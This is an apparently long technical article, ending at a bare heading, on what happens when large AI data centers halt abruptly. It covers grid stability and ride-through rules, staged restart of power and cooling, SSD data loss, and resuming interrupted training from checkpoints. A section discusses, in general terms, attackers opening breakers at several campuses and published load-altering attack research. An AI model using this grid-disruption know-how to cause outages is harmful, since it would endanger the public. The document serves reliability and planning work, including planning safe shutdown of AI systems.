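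Dominion, the local utility, reported in its preliminary findings that load dropped in two waves. The first wave removed 2,970 MW, close to the roughly 3,000 MW that Henry gave for the whole event. That loss raised the voltage, which drove more sites onto backup power and removed another 1,099 MW about a minute later. One data center also fed current back into the faulted line three times, which would endanger a repair crew that assumed the line was dead.

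The frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Nearby generators helped hold the voltage down, while operators and automatic protection disconnected capacitor banks. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

Residents noticed flickering lights and odd noises from their refrigerators, according to a sensor company quoted in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026). PJM said that day that its reliability had not suffered. In November, PJM (2026) asked federal regulators to approve new rules and wrote that the transfers had "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". Both statements can be true, because the grid coped but had less room for a larger loss than PJM wanted.

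A rise in frequency alone is unlikely to bring down the Eastern grid, which links PJM with most of the United States and Canada east of the Rockies. In the two events, the frequency rose by roughly 0.024 to 0.031 hertz per gigawatt lost. Eastern generators must stay connected up to 60.5 hertz, and a simple extrapolation suggests that exceeding this limit would take a loss of 16 to 21 GW. PJM serves around 10 GW of large computing sites now, but it forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. The extrapolation is also somewhat optimistic, because plants already at minimum output cannot reduce their output further.

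Local voltage is the more immediate concern. Dominion's two main data center clusters have separate peaks of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, so the July loss was around 60 percent of their combined maximum. Shutting down both clusters could cause a considerably larger loss.

### Texas limits and ride-through rules

The Texas grid can withstand a smaller sudden loss of demand than the Eastern grid because it is smaller and only weakly connected to its neighbors. ERCOT (2026) puts the most it can lose at once without risking unstable frequency at 3,200 MW. ERCOT (2025) counted 13 events between 2020 and 2023 in which demand from one or more large sites dropped significantly after a fault. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) explained that computing equipment often reacts to shallow voltage dips that older kinds of large customers mostly ride through.

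ERCOT simulated short circuits at 147 points on a grid model with about 20 GW of large loads to estimate how much load a single fault could remove (Cheng, 2026, *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*). Four groups of sites, two in West Texas and two farther north, could each drop more than 3,200 MW. According to *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (Cheng and Huang, 2026), none of the four was yet operating above that level in June.

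State regulators approved ride-through rules for large computing sites on July 9, 2026, and the rules took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out how long a site must tolerate each level of voltage:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum ride-through time |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No time limit |
| 80% to below 90% | 2 seconds |
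| 50% to below 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to below 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Each of the six dips in Virginia in 2024 would have fallen within these limits, since the longest lasted 0.066 seconds. A site may reduce its demand during a deep dip, but it must return to at least 90 percent within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It must also stay connected indefinitely at frequencies between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz. If a site fails to ride through, its owner must investigate and fix the cause. ERCOT may require the site to disconnect in the meantime if it poses an imminent risk.

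Industry groups opposed parts of the rules. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers argued that ERCOT had no authority to impose such standards on retail customers and wanted to call them guidance. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, asked for different thresholds and a later cutoff date. Savalia works for a company that runs data centers, but he thinks the industry should accept ride-through requirements and help write them. He concedes that some existing sites lack the capability and that some design changes would take years.

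A site is exempt if, by the cutoff date of November 14, 2025, it was already running or had completed specified agreements and other steps toward a connection. ERCOT acknowledges that this exempts most existing sites and many planned ones. It also found that new transmission equipment would not fully solve the problem, and that a new paid service to correct surpluses quickly would not be effective. Texas will therefore have to manage the risk from exempt sites for years, partly by planning how much load may connect in one area.

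Outside Texas, binding rules are still being developed. NERC issued an alert in September 2025 after several load losses that planning studies had failed to predict, according to NERC (2026). Companies' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures, so on May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the load drops and power swings happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. The Level 3 alert lists seven "essential actions", but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that they are not mandatory and carry no penalties.

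The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) then ordered NERC to file its first standards for computing loads by December 31. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals in November. NERC's first standards were not due to include minimum ride-through times, which Wharton expected in 2027. PJM's proposal does include them, and it covers existing sites of 50 MW or more, which would have at least a year to comply. If the commission approves it, the proposal would be stricter on older sites than the Texas rules are.

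### Dropping several sites on purpose

Ride-through rules would not stop an attacker who opened the breakers at several campuses, because a site can ride through a disturbance only while it is connected. In Texas, seven campuses of 500 MW each would exceed the 3,200 MW limit. The attacker would need access to the control paths of all seven, possibly at several utilities, and would have to disconnect them at almost the same time, because generators can adjust to a slower loss. The rules would still help by keeping other sites connected when the voltage rose. In Virginia, the second wave was more than a third as large as the first.

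An official who orders power cut to computing campuses to stop an AI system could cause the same problem by accident. Disconnecting a campus helps during a firm load shed, when grid operators cut off customers because power is short. But an order to stop an AI system could come at any time, including a mild spring night when few large generators are running and little energy is stored in their rotating parts. If the sites have backup power, the grid would lose their entire load at once while the servers kept working.

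Stopping the software instead may not avoid this problem, because idle processors use far less power than busy ones. Canceling the work at several campuses at once could remove much of their demand within seconds. An official could avoid most of the danger by warning the grid operator and stopping the sites one after another. This would take some minutes, an acceptable delay unless the emergency is extremely urgent.

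Researchers disagree about how much damage an attacker could do by switching electrical loads on or off. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and H. Vincent Poor modeled an attacker using hijacked internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters to raise demand on the Polish grid by 1 percent at its 2008 summer peak. In the simulation, lines overloaded one after another until 86 percent of the load had lost power. The attack would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners.

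In their reply, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick used a model of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes and paid closer attention to its protective equipment. The attacks could split the grid into separate parts and force it to cut off some customers, but the protection prevented a complete blackout in a wide variety of cases.

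The reply probably better predicts how a real grid would behave, because a model that leaves out protections will exaggerate a cascade. But it is less reassuring about data centers, because automatic load shedding, one of the main protections, corrects a shortage of power, and losing data centers creates a surplus. The grid then relies on generators to reduce their output or disconnect. If too many disconnect, load shedding can deal with the resulting shortage, so the most likely bad outcome is that many customers lose power while most of the grid keeps running.

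Both studies also dealt with household devices, and, as with smart meters, a few data center campuses could have the same effect as millions of them. ERCOT's 2026 simulations do model a sudden loss of data center load, but one caused by a line fault. They compare the size of the drop with a safety limit but don't show how far a cascade would spread if the drop exceeded that limit.

### Why the load has to return slowly

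After a large load disconnects, generators settle at a lower output. If 1.5 GW then came back in one step under the Texas conditions used earlier, the frequency would start to fall at 0.45 hertz per second. Texas relays begin to cut off other customers if the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz. The voltage would also drop, perhaps far enough to make some of the sites switch back to their batteries.

The effect of a large load returning all at once depends on how long it has been off. Texas requires a site to return within two seconds of a dip, when the generators have barely adjusted and the returning load restores the old balance. Ten minutes later, the generators have adjusted to the lower demand, so the same load returning all at once upsets the new balance.

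NERC therefore recommends that operating agreements with large sites include ramp rates, which limit how quickly demand may rise. At 50 MW per minute, for example, 1,500 MW would take half an hour to return. In July 2026 the Virginia data centers came back faster, at an average of at least 127 MW per minute, apparently without further trouble. PJM has not yet written general ramp-rate requirements and deferred them in its November filing. After a mass shutdown in PJM's territory, an orderly return would depend heavily on individual agreements and on owners cooperating with the control room.

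Switching sites off and on repeatedly is worse for the grid than dropping them once. After a single drop, the disturbance fades as generators adjust, but with repeated switching, each change can arrive while they are still correcting for the previous one. In large grids, generators in one region also naturally swing against those in another, and changes in demand that match the rhythm of these swings can make them grow. Sajjad Amini, Fabio Pasqualetti and Hamed Mohsenian-Rad studied this kind of attack in *Dynamic Load Altering Attacks Against Power System Stability* (2018). An attacker who can keep adjusting demand in response to the grid may need to control less demand than one who makes a single large change.

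Repeated changes in load can also wear out generators, because each change slightly twists their long steel shafts. In a preliminary screening of power variations of up to 25 MW, ERCOT (2026) found that larger variations affected significantly more generators. The screening addressed the ordinary fluctuations of computing loads, which are much faster than those a substation breaker could produce. The slower swings between regions are therefore the more realistic danger from repeated disconnection.

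Voltage equipment also needs time between changes. After a large drop in load, operators disconnect capacitor banks, which generally have to discharge for several minutes before anyone can safely reconnect them. If the load returns sooner, the voltage may sag without the banks to support it. When a false trigger shuts down several large campuses, the grid operator needs time to prepare for each one's return, even though whoever discovers the error will want to close the breakers at once.

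## Restoring power and cooling after an abrupt halt

A large data center stops completely only when its grid supply, generators and batteries are all off. The events in Northern Virginia showed that losing the grid supply alone is not enough. Firefighters are the people most likely to cause a complete stop, because live equipment endangers them. In October 2022, batteries caught fire in the basement of a South Korean building that housed a data center for the internet company Kakao, and the fire department cut power to the whole building, according to EPRI's *Failure Event*. In March 2026, firefighters in the United Arab Emirates cut power to an Amazon data center and also shut off its generators.

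A site that loses both its grid supply and its generators drains its batteries before it stops, so it has to restart with no battery reserve. An emergency power-off button can stop a single hall just as completely, but it leaves the batteries charged.

### The first seconds without coolant

A recent AI rack can draw about 130 kW, as much as a hundred or so American homes. Air can't practically remove that much heat from one rack, so pumps push liquid through narrow channels in cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit on top of the chips. A coolant distribution unit circulates the liquid through a group of racks and transfers the heat to the building's water loop.

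*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models the temperature *T* of such a rack as a balance between heat produced and heat removed:

*C* × *dT/dt* = *Q* − (*T* − *T*ᵣₒₒₘ)/*R* − *γ* × *ṁ* × (*T* − *T*ᵢₙ)

*C* is the heat needed to warm the rack by one degree, and *Q* is the heat from the computers. The term with *R* is the small amount that escapes into the room through the chassis. The last term is the heat the liquid carries away. It depends on the flow *ṁ*, a conversion factor *γ*, and the temperature *T*ᵢₙ at which the liquid arrives, typically 27°C. If the flow stops, the last term is zero. Ignoring the small loss to the room, the time to warm by Δ*T* is then:

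*t* = *C* × Δ*T* / *Q*

Suppose a chip gives off 1,000 W into a cold plate containing half a kilogram of copper and 50 grams of water. Warming the copper and water by one degree takes about 400 joules, so the temperature rises by 2.5 degrees per second. A chip that starts 40 degrees below its limit reaches it in 16 seconds. The actual time depends on the design, but it is seconds rather than minutes. Chips slow down and then switch off when they get too hot, so overheating usually causes a failed job rather than a ruined processor.

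In a complete stop, the chips stop producing heat when the pumps stop moving liquid, so there is little danger. The danger is greater if the UPS batteries power the servers but not the pumps, because the chips can then overheat within seconds. Owners therefore usually put the pumps on the UPS as well. The chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool the building's water, need far more power and often have to wait for the generators. Until then, the cold water in the pipes and any storage tanks can absorb the heat for a few minutes. The risk of overheating within seconds returns at restart if a rack starts work before its pumps are running.

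### A staged restart in order

Operators have to restart equipment in stages because much of it draws more power when starting than when running, and each part depends on others that have to start first. The sizes and delays below are engineering rules of thumb and vary with the equipment.

Staff first find out why the power went off and whether anything is burned, wet or short-circuited. Closing a breaker onto a short circuit can cause an electrical explosion that kills the person standing at the cabinet. These checks might take half an hour if someone pressed a button by mistake, or days after a fire. Staff also open the breakers inside the site so that returning power reaches one part at a time.

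The transformers come next. Normally, the magnetic flux in a transformer's core swings between −*Φ* and +*Φ* with each cycle of the voltage. If someone connects the transformer just as the voltage crosses zero, the flux starts instead from whatever magnetism the core has kept since it was last on, *φ*ᵣ:

*φ*(*t*) = *Φ*(1 − cos *ωt*) + *φ*ᵣ

Here *ω* is 2π times the grid frequency. Half a cycle later, the flux would reach 2*Φ* + *φ*ᵣ, more than twice its normal peak. The iron saturates long before that, and the transformer draws an inrush current that is often 8 to 12 times its rated current. The inrush fades within a second or so in a small transformer but can last much longer in a big one. It may trip relays meant to protect against short circuits, although modern relays can usually distinguish the two by the shape of the current. Energizing dozens of transformers together can also lower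 the voltage across the site, so crews connect them one or a few at a time.

The switchgear's breakers and relays run on separate batteries that typically last several hours. After a longer halt, crews may have to recharge the batteries first, because a breaker whose relay has no power won't open during a fault. Each breaker takes seconds to close, but a campus can have hundreds. If generators are already running, staff must also synchronize them with the grid before connecting the two, or they may wreck a generator.

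A UPS usually takes on load gradually, over 10 to 30 seconds, and then recharges its batteries. The chargers commonly draw about a tenth of the unit's rated power, for an hour or so with lithium-ion batteries and often much longer with lead-acid ones. Charging faster overloads the supply and heats the batteries. If crews disconnected batteries during the halt, reconnecting them is also hazardous. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center owners, warns that a surge of current can make some cells fail and go into thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction that is hard to stop. A more ordinary mistake is to restart the servers while the batteries are still empty, so that the next power interruption halts them at once.

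Cooling has to come back before the servers, starting with the pumps. A pump motor wired straight to the supply draws around six times its running current for a few seconds, but an electronic speed control avoids most of that. A conventional chiller may need 5 to 15 minutes to return to full cooling, while fast-restart models need only a few. Opening a valve too quickly can damage the pipes by sending a pressure surge through the shared loop, and a leak over live electronics could easily cost more than the original halt. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* notes that these surges can exceed the stress the pipes are rated for.

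Network switches take several minutes to start. They and the services that assign addresses, check passwords and keep the time must be working before the servers need them. Servers that start too early may keep retrying or time out, and staff then have to fix them by hand.

Storage recovery time is the hardest to predict. Storage may be ready in minutes if its records are consistent, but checking and rebuilding damaged data can take hours or days. If staff let users back on while some storage machines are still off, the system may treat the copies of data on those machines as lost and flood the network by making new ones.

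Staff restore power to the racks last, in groups, because starting a whole hall at once may trip its breakers, which the crew would then have to reset. When a server gets power, its power supply charges internal capacitors and draws several times its normal current for a few milliseconds. The fans may then run at full speed until the machine has started. Many power strips can switch their outlets on in sequence to spread out these surges. The grid operator may also limit how fast the campus's total load can rise. Starting and testing an AI server can take ten minutes or more, and staff should give it work only after that.

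### When a restart needs more power than normal running

Suppose a campus normally draws 100 MW and its supply breakers allow 110 MW. The grid supply fails, the generators don't start, and the batteries run the servers, pumps and network for five minutes until they are empty. When grid power returns, everything starts at once. All the servers run jobs immediately, although some are normally idle. The chillers run at full power because the water warmed up while they were off. The battery chargers draw 10 MW, a tenth of the UPS units' combined 100 MW rating.

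| Load in MW | Servers | Chillers | Battery recharge | Pumps, network and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 80 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| Everything at once | 88 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 124 |
| Staged, before any racks start | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| Staged, with half the racks | 44 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 72 |

Starting everything at once puts the site 14 MW over its limit, not counting the brief inrush to the transformers. Breakers tolerate a small overload for a while. If they trip after five minutes, the batteries will have regained 0.83 MWh (10 MW for a twelfth of an hour). The servers, pumps and network now need 92 MW, which would use up that energy in about 33 seconds. Diesel generators typically need 10 to 30 seconds to start and take over, if they start this time. The second halt could therefore be more abrupt than the first, and it would interrupt many servers partway through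 recovery.

In a staged restart, the crew would wait to start the second half of the racks until the batteries were full. The batteries delivered 84 MW for five minutes, or 7 MWh, so recharging them at 10 MW takes 42 minutes, or slightly longer with losses. If the crew then releases the waiting jobs gradually, the load stays within the limit. The owner loses perhaps an hour of computing, but the delay is worthwhile because it reduces the risk of a second halt.

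### British Airways, Daejeon and the Emirates

British Airways blamed a rushed restoration for its data center failure in May 2017. The airline canceled all flights from Heathrow and Gatwick, affecting 75,000 passengers, according to Fortune (2017). Willie Walsh, chief executive of its parent company, said an electrical engineer had disconnected the UPS. He said the company could ordinarily have fixed this in a couple of hours and probably wouldn't have canceled flights. But "the power was restored in an uncontrolled fashion", he said (Skift, 2017), and this damaged servers, power units and distribution panels. Walsh later estimated the cost at up to £58 million, and the airline sued its data center supplier, according to IT Pro's *British Airways sues data centre supplier for 2017 outage*.

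This is the company's own account. BTW Media points out that the company first described a general power supply problem and changed its account over several days, and that no independent forensic report has been published. The airline was also rejecting a trade union's claim that it could have avoided the failure by not outsourcing its IT staff. A hasty reconnection could have prolonged the outage, but overloading a supply normally trips breakers and lowers the voltage, and doesn't usually destroy servers. The company's phrase "exceptional power surge" suggests that the voltage was too high, but its public statements don't make clear where the surge came from.

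The South Korean government's outage in September 2025 began during work to improve safety at the National Information Resources Service data center in Daejeon, which houses hundreds of government computer systems. Contractors were moving aging lithium-ion batteries from the server floor to the basement. Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) describes how one battery pack in the basement went into thermal runaway and started a fire that burned for almost a day.

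An official told reporters that the workers had shut off the power before disconnecting the cables, and fire authorities supported that account. The Korea Times (2025) reported speculation that they hadn't, and explained that disconnecting a UPS's direct-current cables under power can make the voltage spike and start a fire. In September 2026, state auditors blamed illegal electrical work by an unregistered company, a weak initial response and poor backup and recovery arrangements. 김 (2026), in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, reported that the work had gone ahead with the power on and that the manuals were on PCs. Any procedure that staff will need when the computers are down is worth printing.

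The fire directly damaged 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them. The restart followed much the same order as the one above. Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)* reported that the precision air conditioning was back at 5:30 a.m. on September 28. By 7 a.m., more than half of the network equipment and 763 of the 767 core security devices were running again. The ministry planned to start the 551 systems in sequence once the network and security equipment was stable, checking that each service worked.

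Recovery still took months. The government later raised its count of affected systems from 647 to 709, and 357 of them were running after 21 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. Staff had prioritized the most important systems, restoring 77.5 percent of those in the top grade. If the early count of 96 damaged systems was about right, about 250 undamaged systems were still off at that point. Many of them probably depended on other systems or on shared equipment that the fire had destroyed.

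The last systems came back after 95 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The outage disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and cremation bookings just before a major holiday. The government also permanently lost its G-Drive, where officials stored their work files. BEST Magazine put the loss at 858 terabytes and reported that G-Drive was the only one of the 96 destroyed systems without a backup.

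Amazon's outage in the United Arab Emirates began on March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones hit two of its data centers. One strike started a fire in Amazon's mec1-az2 zone. Amazon confirmed on its status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, that the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators". Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. It expected to reconnect the zone within several hours of getting permission, but soon raised its estimate to at least a day because the buildings, cooling and power systems needed repairs.

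Fighting the fires also caused water damage, Amazon said in a statement carried by Fortune (2026). CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, citing Business Insider, reported that the water at one site was more than an inch deep and that the damage knocked out over a dozen racks of cloud servers. In mid-September, Amazon announced that it could not restore the data and other resources that customers had kept only in mec1-az2, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach.

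The drones, the fire and the water probably destroyed the data, rather than the power cut. But the power cut meant that the local authorities controlled when the site could restart. An owner whose site is shut down after an official order could likewise have equipment ready to start but no permission to start it.

### What a power cut does to servers and drives

Servers can suffer lasting trouble from a power cut even without a fire or flood. El-Sayed and Schroeder (2013), in *Reading between the lines of failure logs*, studied nine years of records from ten computing clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They compared the chance that a part would fail in the month after a power or cooling problem with the chance in a random month:

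| Event | Main board failures | Memory failures | Servers needing unscheduled hardware maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power outage | 16 times as likely | 5 times | About 25% |
| Power spike | 17 times | 14 times | About 25% |
| UPS failure | 27 times | 9 times | 28% |
| Chiller failure | 11 times | 5 times | Not given |

Processor failures did not clearly increase after power problems. Higher average temperatures didn't increase failures either, within the range the laboratory recorded, so El-Sayed and Schroeder attributed the heat damage mostly to short periods of extreme temperature. This supports fully restoring cooling before restarting the servers, even if running them briefly without full cooling seems harmless.

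The multiples are large partly because failures were rare in an ordinary month. They also don't prove that the power cut broke the parts. Some parts may already have been weak and failed on restart, and a poor electricity supply could have caused both the outage and the later failures. The maintenance figures are more useful to an owner planning a restart. If a quarter of the servers need unplanned work within a month, a cluster of 10,000 would need 2,500 repairs or checks, and few owners keep enough spare parts and technicians for that.

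A later study of supercomputer logs by Das, Mueller and Rountree found that the external environment was not strongly correlated with the root causes of server failures. This is compatible with the Los Alamos results, since power problems may be rare enough to cause only a small share of all failures and still be very damaging when they happen. The Los Alamos figures are more relevant to an abrupt halt, but they come from machines much older than today's AI servers. Liquid cooling, far denser power equipment and thousands of closely linked graphics processors could all change the numbers, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

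At Los Alamos, power outages increased software failures even more than hardware failures. In the week after an outage, a server was 45 times as likely as usual to have a software failure. Most of these failures involved storage, although storage systems have mechanisms to protect data during a power cut.

Tests on solid-state drives suggest one reason. A drive keeps a map of where it has stored each piece of data, and it holds recent changes to the map in temporary memory because constantly rewriting the map would be slow. If the electricity fails, a large capacitor is supposed to supply enough power to save those changes. *Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault* (Zheng, Tucek and colleagues, 2013) reports that 13 of 15 drives misbehaved when their power was cut. A larger version of the study, *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault* (Zheng, Tucek and colleagues,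 2016), covered 17 drives from six manufacturers and more than 3,000 power cuts. Fourteen of the drives misbehaved, including some sold for business use.

The researchers built hardware that cut the power directly, so neither the drive nor the computer could shut down in an orderly way. They filled the drives with records that each contained a checksum, a time and the intended location, and checked the records after every cut. Some records had random errors, and others were only partly written. Sometimes a newer record had survived while an older one was missing, which can cause problems for software that relies on the order of its writes. One drive lost access to a third of its storage after eight cuts, and another stopped working after 136.

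The tests were deliberately harsh, with the drives writing as fast as they could, and the drive models are more than a decade old. Many current data center drives have better protection. An owner can check its drives by cutting power to a few samples under load, which costs very little compared with an AI cluster.

The capacitor also takes time to charge after power returns, typically up to a minute. A well-designed drive operates more cautiously until then. Other drives could lose data if the power fails again before the capacitor has charged, as it might when a rushed restart trips a breaker. Every drive that failed the tests lost data that should have survived, so a file that a training cluster had apparently finished saving before the halt could still be damaged.

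## Restarting an interrupted training run

Once power, cooling and storage are working again, the interrupted training run resumes from a checkpoint and repeats everything computed since that checkpoint. This usually takes less time than the machines spent idle. A more serious danger is that the run resumes from damaged or mismatched data and nobody notices for days.

### Why one failure stops every chip

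A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one graphics processor (GPU), so companies split it across a group of GPUs. They set up several such groups, each with an identical copy of the model and different training text. In every step, each group predicts the next words in its text and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's numbers to improve the predictions. The groups then average their gradients over the network and all apply the same update.

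This keeps the copies identical, but no group can start the next step until every group has contributed its gradient. One failed GPU can therefore stop all the others, and the cause may not be obvious. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a hung job writes nothing to its logs until a timer runs out, often after 30 or 60 minutes.

To resume exactly where it stopped, a run needs the optimizer's saved averages as well as the model's weights. The optimizer is the part of the program that updates the weights, and it keeps running averages of past gradients for each one. According to Wan and colleagues, the common Adam optimizer uses six times as much memory as the weights. At that ratio, a model with 405 billion weights of two bytes each would need about 0.8 terabytes for the weights and 4.9 terabytes for the optimizer. If a run restarts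 without the optimizer's averages, its first updates may be the wrong size and undo some of the progress.

The run also needs a record of which training text it has already used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists smaller items in a checkpoint, including the step number, the schedule that sets the size of the updates, and the state of the random-number generators. A run can usually continue without the random state, but engineers then can't repeat earlier steps exactly to check them.

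All of this sits in GPU and server memory, which loses its contents when the power is cut. An abrupt halt therefore erases every step since the last checkpoint, along with any checkpoint still being copied to storage. A few minutes' warning would prevent most of the loss. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a feature that saves a job's current results before ending it, but this only helps if whoever stops the job uses it instead of cutting the power.

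### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose that each save holds up training for a time *δ*, that failures occur on average every *M*, and that the run saves at intervals of *τ*. The share of time it wastes is then roughly:

*waste* = *δ*/*τ* + *τ*/(2*M*)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this average holds however the failures are distributed over time. The waste is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the formula that John Young published in 1974:

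*τ* = √(2*δM*)

If a save takes 30 seconds and failures occur every three hours (10,800 seconds), the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 10,800), or 805 seconds (about 13 minutes). An average failure then erases 6.7 minutes of work, or about 11,200 GPU-hours on 100,000 GPUs.

Three hours between failures is realistic for about 16,000 GPUs, but a larger cluster fails more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, estimates one failure every 18 minutes at that scale. The best interval between saves would then be 4.2 minutes. Each failure would waste only about 3,500 GPU-hours, but 80 failures a day would waste 12 percent of the cluster's time, and saving would take another 12 percent.

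Young's formula leaves out the time a run needs to recover, which matters when failures are this frequent. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, added a recovery time *R*:

*τ* = *δ* + √(2*δ*(*M* + *R*) + *δ*²)

With a ten-minute recovery, the best interval at 100,000 GPUs rises from 4.2 to 5.8 minutes.

Companies have mostly addressed the problem by shortening the time training waits for each save. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a system in which each GPU copies its state to the server's ordinary memory in several seconds and then resumes training, while a background process sends the copy to shared storage. ByteDance's newer system, ByteRobust, delayed training by 0.04 seconds or less in tests, so it can save after every step. But those frequent copies stay in or near the servers, and copies are usually sent to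 shared storage less often.

### When the nearby copies disappear too

The quickest recovery methods need other servers to stay on. If one server fails, its replacement fetches the missing state from another server's memory without waiting for shared storage. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that this kind of recovery helped raise the productive share of its largest training job's time from 85 to 97 percent.

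ByteRobust copies each machine's state to a partner outside the groups of machines that engineers might remove together. Wan and colleagues chose this design because they observed that failures are typically independent and that several machines rarely fail at once. In their tests, the worst case was a network switch failure that took out 32 machines. A facility-wide halt stops every machine and its partner at once, so both copies in memory are lost.

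The run then has to resume from durable storage, which keeps its data without power. Meta's system writes a durable checkpoint every 100 steps, or every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds a step. A facility-wide halt would therefore discard 17 minutes of work on average, or about 28,000 GPU-hours on 100,000 GPUs. If power and cooling took an hour to restore, the idle GPUs would lose another 100,000 GPU-hours, so saving more often would do little to reduce the total loss, as long as the last durable copy is readable.

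ByteRobust also keeps copies on the servers' own solid-state drives, which can survive a power cut. Whether these copies are enough depends on how many machines fail to restart. Suppose 1,200 machines have swapped copies in pairs. If 1 percent of them don't start, the chance that at least one pair has lost both machines is about 5 percent. If 5 percent don't start, the chance is about 77 percent. Technicians could still move a drive from a dead server to a working one, but that takes time, and the drive may have lost data in the power cut.

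Spreading a run over several buildings gives better protection. Meta tested its system on 98,000 GPUs in four buildings, with 12 complete copies of the model, each inside one building. Cutting power to one building would stop about three copies, but the others could continue. In tests on 256 GPUs, stopping three copies at once temporarily disrupted training, but the model's accuracy returned to normal. At full scale, Salpekar and colleagues stopped only one copy.

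The newest recovery methods also rely on surviving hardware, so only a conventional restart is possible after a facility-wide halt. *Leto* (2026) describes recovering on surviving hardware, using a small buffer to undo an update if a failure interrupts it. In tests on 16 GPUs, *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) reports repairing a communication fault in under a second, compared with 33 minutes for a conventional restart from a checkpoint three updates old and 88 minutes from one 18 updates old.

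### Resuming step by step

Staff should test the hardware first, since some machines that worked before the halt may now be faulty. When a job fails with a communication error, ByteRobust runs NVIDIA's diagnostic program, then tests data exchange between the GPUs in each machine, and then between neighboring machines. If a calculation has gone wrong, it can have every machine train a small reference model for one step on the same input and remove any machine whose output differs by even one bit.

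The run also needs enough working machines. ByteDance keeps four spares for a job of 1,024 machines, which covers ordinary failures on about 99 percent of days. If 1 percent of the machines didn't restart after a halt, the job would need ten spares. Reflection AI keeps a larger share of its machines in reserve. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), training jobs use 16 of the 18 servers in each rack, and the other two run less important work until a job needs them.

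A scheduler then assigns the machines and starts the software. When ByteDance requeued a whole job on 16,384 GPUs, the job took 768 seconds (almost 13 minutes) to resume. Much of that time went into reinstalling the software environment, which would also be necessary to some extent after a cluster lost power.

Next, the GPUs set up their connections to one another. This takes longer as the cluster grows, because each GPU has to find the others it will exchange data with. Meta measured 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000, even with its own faster version of the communication software.

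Loading the checkpoint can also be slow, because thousands of servers request data from shared storage at once. If storage delivers 100 gigabytes per second, the 5.7-terabyte state of a 405-billion-weight model takes about a minute to read. If 12 groups each read the whole state, loading takes more than 11 minutes. Instead, one group can read the state and pass it to the others over the much faster network between GPUs.

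Faster storage may not speed up a restart. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that on a cluster of 504 GPUs, loading at restart used on average only 21.5 percent of the storage system's maximum read speed while requests piled up in queues. The bottleneck there seems to have been how the servers requested and received the data.

The first training step is much slower than the rest, because the software has to compile parts of the program and fetch the first batches of text. At Meta it took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

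Engineers can then check the resumed run by comparing its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text, with the values recorded before the interruption. ByteDance sometimes goes back several steps after changing its code and checks that the new loss values match the old ones bit for bit. The same test works after a halt if the old values are on a system that kept running. An exact match requires the same text, random state and arrangement of GPUs, and calculations that always give the same result for the same input. If the run resumes on a different number of GPUs, they add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so engineers can expect only a close match.

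A training run doesn't return to full speed immediately after a successful restart. Reflection AI trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs and recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. After that step, the run took 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent, so a typical restart took about an hour. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had returned to speed.

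### Errors that pass unnoticed

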